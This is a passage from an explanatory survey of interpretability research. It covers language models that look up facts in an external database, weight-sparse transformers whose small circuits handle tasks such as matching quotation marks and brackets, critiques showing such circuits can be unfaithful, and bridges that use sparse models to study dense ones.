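This is close to the key-value account of ordinary MLP layers, except that only $k$ entries can contribute to each lookup. Because the lookup uses the model's internal vector instead of the exact tokens, two wordings of a question can reach the same entry. But an investigator can't tell from the text which entry the model will read, or what its key stands for.

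Models are easiest to inspect when their facts are kept outside the network. *Limited Memory Language Models* query a database of facts while they write. To train them, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) first extracts facts from the training text and inserts database lookups where they occur. The training loss includes the query but excludes the value it returns, so a model that reads about Michael Jordan learns to look up his sport at that point and gets no practice in predicting "basketball" there. These models were more factually accurate than standard ones and understood language about as well.

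Each lookup leaves a readable record of the question and the value returned, and someone can correct or delete a database entry without touching the weights. Deleting the entry removes the fact only if the model hasn't also learned it elsewhere. The model would still train on any facts that the extraction step missed, and it might infer others from what remains. An auditor would have to disconnect the database and apply the same tests for hidden knowledge as for any other model.

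### Transformers made mostly of zeros

Moving facts out of the weights does little to explain the calculations that use them. To make such calculations easier to understand, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with ordinary dense matrices and gradually increased the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

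Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

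The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal selects the matching closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve some other purpose.

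Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. With invented numbers, two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates a nested list from a flat one. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so the circuit wrongly treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count brackets in a similar way.

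These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A comment on the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, treats the need to train new models as a downside worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

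### Small circuits can still mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search could also find a circuit for a task the model had no reason to learn. In this task, the circuit had to continue text such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

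Some nodes also changed their function when the search removed the rest of the model. In one circuit, a node tracked the gender of the first name in the sentence, but in the full model its activation at the last token didn't depend on that name. In another test, many searches found a circuit that chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. This rule worked on the search examples, where the two names always differed in gender, but failed when both names had the same gender. The full model still got 81% of those same-gender cases right.

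Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and using averages may have given more faithful circuits. Drori blames the search for circuits, not sparse training. Adversarial testing of the kind Bushnaq and colleagues used on ordinary models may be the remedy, since a bad test of a circuit is still bad when the model is sparse.

### Describing one weight at a time

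Researchers can avoid choosing a task by examining each weight on ordinary text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one nonzero MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs as candidate descriptions of those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

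To score a description of a weight, the researchers removed the weight and then restored it in only part of the text. Restoring it only where the description applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the description didn't apply had to undo no more than 25%. They also excluded descriptions that applied to more than half of the text. For one weight in the OpenAI model, restoring it where the description "import or from" applied undid 100% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

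The researchers tested each description on the text used to write it, then on new text. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

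The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The share of weights that can be reliably described is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear function that the programs couldn't express, since most of the programs checked only one or two nearby tokens. Weights with a large effect on the loss passed more often, at a rate of about a quarter in the sparse models. But a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, so an investigator would still have to find out what the weight contributes and how it combines with others.

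### Using a sparse model to study a dense one

Sparse models need too much compute to replace the largest dense ones, so Gao and colleagues tried using them to study dense models instead. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon also affected the dense model's output, though less strongly.

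The bridges have so far connected only small models. As with activation patching, a change carried across a bridge can control the dense model even if that model normally computes its answer another way. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model does. These bridged models would explain the large model only on the kinds of text the researchers had thought to include.
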